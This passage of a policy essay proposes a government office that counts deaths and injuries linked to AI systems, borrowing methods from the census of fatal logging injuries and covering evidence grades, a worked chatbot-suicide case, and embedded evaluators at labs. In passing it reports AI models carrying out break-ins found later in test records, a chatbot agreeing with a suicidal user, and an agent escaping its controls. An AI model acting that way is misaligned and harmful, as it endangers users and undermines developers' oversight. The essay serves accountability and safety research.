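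But these routes work best for incidents that somebody already suspects. Alabama's subpoena came about a month after OpenAI had announced its role in the breach. Nobody sued over Anthropic's break-ins, because the victims Anthropic reached had not known about them, and no employee could have leaked them before the review. That review was voluntary, and a company that never checked its old test records would have had nothing to disclose and would have looked safer than Anthropic.

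AI developers control evidence against themselves, as do employers who hide injuries. News monitoring misses most non-fatal logging injuries, and it would also miss most harms from an AI model used only within the company that built it.

An injured logger knows he is hurt and usually knows how it happened. He can go to a hospital, whose records researchers can search, or answer a survey. But a survey of companies would not have found Anthropic's break-ins in June 2026, because the companies would have honestly answered that they knew of nothing.

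## What would a fuller count of serious AI harms require?

A government could copy much of CFOI's method for AI. A small office could search public records for deaths and serious injuries linked to AI systems, confirm each case and publish a yearly total. No country seems to have such an office. The office would still miss harms that only a developer can see, so it would also need access to evidence inside companies.

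### From a news story to a confirmed case

The office should start by counting people who died or were hospitalized, because these harms leave records that the developer doesn't control. Counting people also avoids the argument over whether one faulty model causes one incident or hundreds. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), recommend starting with severe, narrowly defined events so that minor reports don't overwhelm the staff. They cite the Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel Initiative, which first monitored a narrow set of harmful events and later expanded. This count would leave out fraud, privacy violations and wrongly refused benefits, so a low total would not prove that AI does little harm.

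Staff would search the news, court filings and existing AI incident databases. They would also collect crash reports from NHTSA, medical device reports from the FDA, and the incident reports that developers send to state governments. Families would need a simple reporting form, since they may be the first to know that a chatbot was involved. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also recommends combining compulsory, voluntary and public reports, because each has gaps.

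Coroners may be the weakest source, since few have any reason to check whether someone had used a chatbot. If investigators routinely asked whether the dead person had discussed their plans or symptoms with an AI system, they might find more cases than a better news search would.

CFOI normally requires two independent documents linking a death to work. An AI office should apply that rule to the system's involvement as well as to the death. Staff could list cases with only one source separately. They would match reports by name, date and place, and fill in the developer's name only once someone had established it. Otherwise they might count the same event twice, once under "unknown" and once under the company that later admitted its role.

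Staff would then grade how strongly the evidence implicates the AI system. CFOI doesn't need such grades, but an AI office could use a four-level scale.

| Grade | Evidence required | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | The system's own action injured the person | A driverless taxi hits a cyclist |
| Strong | Records show that the system encouraged or enabled a harmful act, and the person then did it | A patient takes a dangerous dose that a chatbot recommended |
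| Possible | Records show relevant conversations, but other causes could explain the harm | A man with a long history of depression discusses suicide with a chatbot |
| Use only | The person used the system, but nobody has found a relevant conversation | A student who died had a chatbot on her phone |

A "direct" grade would not mean that the system was at fault, since the cyclist might have ridden through a red light. The main total should include only direct and strong cases, with the number of possible cases shown beside it. Staff would keep the "use only" cases on file, since better evidence might appear. Two people should grade each case separately, and the office should publish how often they disagree.

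The case files would have to be confidential, as CFOI's are. But if the office never named developers, readers could not tell which products were dangerous. The office could publish totals for each developer when there were enough cases to avoid identifying anyone who died.

States should also give the office full copies of developers' reports, in confidence. Staff could then publish how many confirmed cases were missing from those reports, which outsiders cannot work out from California's anonymised summaries. Before calling the missing cases under-reporting, staff would have to exclude deaths that developers had no duty to report, which under current state laws would be nearly all the deaths.

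### One death, step by step

Suppose a 24-year-old man in Ohio kills himself. A local newspaper quotes his sister, who says he had talked to a chatbot every night for months. Staff find the story and obtain his death certificate. Both documents record the death, but only the story mentions the chatbot, and its only source for that is his sister.

Staff write to the sister, the coroner and the developer. The sister unlocks his phone and sends the conversations from his last month. On most nights the chatbot gave him a helpline number, but on the last two it agreed with him that nothing would get better. The developer does not reply, so staff cannot tell whether its safety software flagged the messages or whether he had deleted other conversations. Months later the family sues, and three more newspapers cover the death. Staff match the lawsuit to the existing case by name, so they do not count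 the death twice.

The man had also lost his job and had been ill for years. The graders would probably call the case "possible". They might call it "strong" if the chatbot had urged him to act on a plan.

A falling tree kills a logger whatever he was thinking, but to decide whether the chatbot contributed to this man's death, the graders have to judge what he would have done without it. Even a complete set of conversations cannot settle that. An incomplete set could also make the chatbot seem more or less responsible than it was, because the graders might see only the helpline numbers or only the conversations from the last two nights.

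Another difficulty is that a person who dies by suicide may have used a chatbot by coincidence. In a December 2025 survey that Mengesha and colleagues cite, 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information. If people who killed themselves were typical of American adults in this respect, about a third of them would have used one this way even if chatbots had no effect on suicide. This problem hardly exists in logging, because when someone is found dead under a felled tree, the tree almost certainly killed them.

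The office's total would therefore be a count of documented cases, not an estimate of how many deaths chatbots cause. To make that estimate, researchers would have to compare chatbot users with similar people who did not use chatbots. They would also have to include people a chatbot had talked out of suicide, since a count of deaths would miss them.

### What other industries have learned

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, rail, nuclear power and healthcare. Their most encouraging example is the reporting of collisions between commercial aircraft and birds or other animals. One study estimated that 91% of these collisions were reported to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Most reports came through one main system, but at least ten others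 contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of reports and added details to another 7% that someone else had submitted.

An AI office should also use several overlapping sources, but it could not expect to find 91% of cases. Pilots, mechanics and airport staff can all notice a dead bird or a dented engine, but often only the user and the developer can see a harmful conversation.

Aviation also has a successful voluntary scheme, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it rather than the FAA, which regulates aviation. NASA removes names from the reports, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use them to punish anyone. The railways copied the scheme, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some of those later left because they thought it was ineffective. A trusted, independent operator is therefore not enough to make companies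 take part, although these figures don't include the share of rail workers the 23 companies employed.

Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would join more readily. Developers compete hard, guard technical information, and have almost no labour unions, which help run some aviation schemes. An office that relied on voluntary reports might receive them mainly from the most careful companies, which would then look the most dangerous.

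Compulsory reporting needs precise definitions. Some state data breach laws did not require companies to report thefts of encrypted data, and companies used this exemption even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Similarly, if a vague rule required developers to report deaths that their chatbots "caused", a developer could avoid reporting by deciding that no deaths qualified. It would be safer to require a report whenever a developer learns that a user has died and the developer's records contain a relevant conversation, and to let the office decide whether the chatbot caused the death.

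The office would also need to see the complaints that companies receive. In a European poll, 81% of people who had reported a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. For AI, the service provider may be a small firm that runs an app on someone else's model, so requiring only large developers to share complaints would miss many of them.

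### Dividing harm by use

A count of harms cannot show whether AI systems are becoming safer unless we also know how much people use them. If driverless cars have 20 crashes in 10 million miles one year and 30 crashes in 20 million miles the next, the number of crashes has risen by half but the rate has fallen from 2 to 1.5 per million miles. Waymo can calculate this rate because it knows how far its cars drive. Outsiders can also calculate it in California, where companies testing automated cars must report their mileage every year.

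Chatbot use has no obvious standard unit, as driving has the mile. The denominator could be users, conversations or hours, and each gives a different rate. If people start to have longer conversations, harm per conversation could rise while harm per hour stays the same. For suicide, the most useful denominator may be the number of people who discuss suicidal thoughts with a chatbot. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, the roughly 850 million weekly users it had by that December would include almost 1.3 million such people.

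Only the companies can measure this directly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) suggests that companies hosting AI models could publish regular figures on users or queries. It cites an index of developers' openness in which information about the effects of deployed models had the lowest average score of any area, 15%.

The office could ask a sample of households how often they use chatbots and for what, without waiting for the companies. The survey behind logging's death rate collects similar information about work. People may misremember or may not want to admit that they discussed suicide, but their answers would at least be independent of the developers.

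### Judging trends from incomplete counts

Two proposals from 2026, with three researchers in common, try to separate changes in danger from changes in use and reporting. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrow the idea of phases from epidemics. They would place each kind of harm in one of six phases:

- no evidence that it has happened
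- rare
- expanding rapidly without effective controls
- persistently common without effective controls
- still common, but with controls that reduce it
- rare because controls work

The researchers correct the incident counts for reporting delays, the amount of use and media attention before choosing a phase. They tested the idea on driverless cars by comparing incidents in the AI Incident Database with the collisions that companies must report to California. From January 2019 to February 2025, the two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship and 0 would mean none. The phases assigned separately to each series agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

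This result is a problem for anyone who wants to judge trends from press reports alone, but the comparison was a hard test for press data. The database had at most four incidents a month and included some from outside California, while the state's reports covered minor collisions that no journalist would write about. News might match official records better for deaths. The exact results also need some caution, since the paper gives the overlap as 85 months but its dates span only 74.

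Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should choose the phase, using the statistics as one input. Their second example, deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), shows how much judgement this can involve. Nobody knows how many people make deepfakes, so the researchers estimated use from the number of "stars" that programmers had given deepfake tools on the website GitHub. Under their six-phase rules, the harm counted as common but controlled. They chose "without effective controls" instead, because they knew of no measure that had reduced the risk overall.

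Mengesha and colleagues propose a simpler method. They estimate harm and use separately for two periods, then classify the change.

| | Use is growing | Use is shrinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm per use is rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use is falling | Mitigating | Receding |

In their example of chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm, the number of bad responses rose between 2024 and 2025, but use grew faster, so they classified the trend as "mitigating". After allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, they gave this label a weight of 59%, "escalating" 10% and "unclassifiable" 32%. They labelled cyberattacks and deepfake scams "unclassifiable" because attackers do not reveal how often they try.

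If a database built from news reports finds a tenth of all incidents every year, its total is far too low but its trend is correct. If journalists become more interested in the subject and the database starts finding a fifth, it will show harm doubling even when the actual amount hasn't changed.

The chatbot example avoids that problem by using OpenAI's figures instead of news reports. But the finding that chatbots became safer per conversation depends on what one company published about its own product.

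### Getting at evidence inside companies

Employees can reveal some of what outsiders cannot see. Bommasani and colleagues write that a whistleblower law must specify whom it protects and what they may disclose. Most existing protections at private companies cover employees, and extending them to contractors would expose more wrongdoing but cost companies more. California's SB 53 protects frontier developers' staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, if they disclose a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. A report of a single chatbot death might meet neither condition. To support a count of deaths, the law would have to protect anyone who gives the office evidence of a serious injury, whether or not the company had broken a rule.

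Whistleblowers can disclose only what they know, and Anthropic's staff did not know about their models' break-ins until they searched old test records. A fuller count would therefore also require companies to keep such records and search them regularly. For each serious case, the records should show which version of the model was running, what it did, whether any software flagged it and who decided what to do next. Wei and Heim share McGregor's worry that lawsuits discourage record-keeping, so the law would have to specify which records companies must keep instead of asking for "adequate" ones.

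Someone outside the company must also be able to inspect the records. When NHTSA investigated possible defects in cars, some manufacturers denied them or gave confusing answers, and one later recalled its cars for the fault NHTSA had identified. An inspector who can only send questions has to rely on the company to answer honestly. CSET recommends an independent agency to investigate major AI incidents, as a separate board does for transport accidents. The agency would need the power to demand system records, but the office counting deaths would not need that power if the agency shared its findings.

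### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies began giving outside researchers desks in their offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it happened much earlier in development.

The terms of independent evaluation have improved quickly. The non-profit evaluator METR (2026) disclosed that when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's staff would have "employee-like access" and would publish their results. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions but can require METR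 to remove some sensitive findings.

Anthropic soon used that power to redact most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and reveal that Anthropic had made redactions. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers go faster. That is plausible for a report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they can't see.

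OpenAI's agreements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developer's controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They may explain publicly how OpenAI limited their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests.

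OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but many researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to the whole arrangement. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Stricter conflict-of-interest rules could address the social ties, but only a law could fully address the threat of withdrawal, because an evaluator that needs the company's permission has a reason to avoid upsetting it.

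None of these evaluators seems to have the job of counting incidents, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that embedded evaluators would "report incidents". As a modest addition to their work, evaluators could publish every three months how many incidents met a fixed definition, how many records they had searched and which systems they could not check. They could send the details to the counting office in confidence. Competitors would learn almost nothing about how a company trains its models from the fact that it had six serious incidents, so the company would have little excuse to redact the number.

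### Cost, privacy, liability and trade secrets

AI cases would cost more than the roughly $1,400 that CFOI spends on each death, because staff would have to read long conversations and argue with lawyers. Even at ten times that cost, an office could investigate 500 cases a year for $7 million. That would be a large sum for a specialist AI agency, since the US AI Safety Institute had $10 million for all of 2024, according to Gailmard and colleagues. Adding the work to an existing statistical programme, whose staff already have agreements with coroners and police departments, would cost less.

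Privacy is a more serious objection. People tell chatbots things they would not tell their families, and a rule that made companies keep every conversation would expose millions of users to leaks to document a few deaths. A narrower rule could require companies to keep a user's records once they learn that the user has died or suffered serious harm. The office should normally ask the family before reading those records. Some evidence would disappear before the company learned of the harm, and some families would refuse, so the count would be less complete.

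Companies will also worry that victims' lawyers will use their reports against them. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Lawmakers could protect what a developer writes to the office while leaving the original conversations and internal records open to the courts. The developer could then be frank without taking evidence away from the family. But it might still say as little as possible, because the office could learn from a candid report which records to look for, and the office's published totals could lead to new lawsuits.

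Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason to withhold information about deaths than about research. To confirm a death, staff need the conversation, the date and the model version, not details of how the company trained the model. Some near misses justify more secrecy, because a description of how an agent escaped its controls could help someone repeat the attack. The office could count such a case immediately and withhold the details until the company had fixed the weakness.
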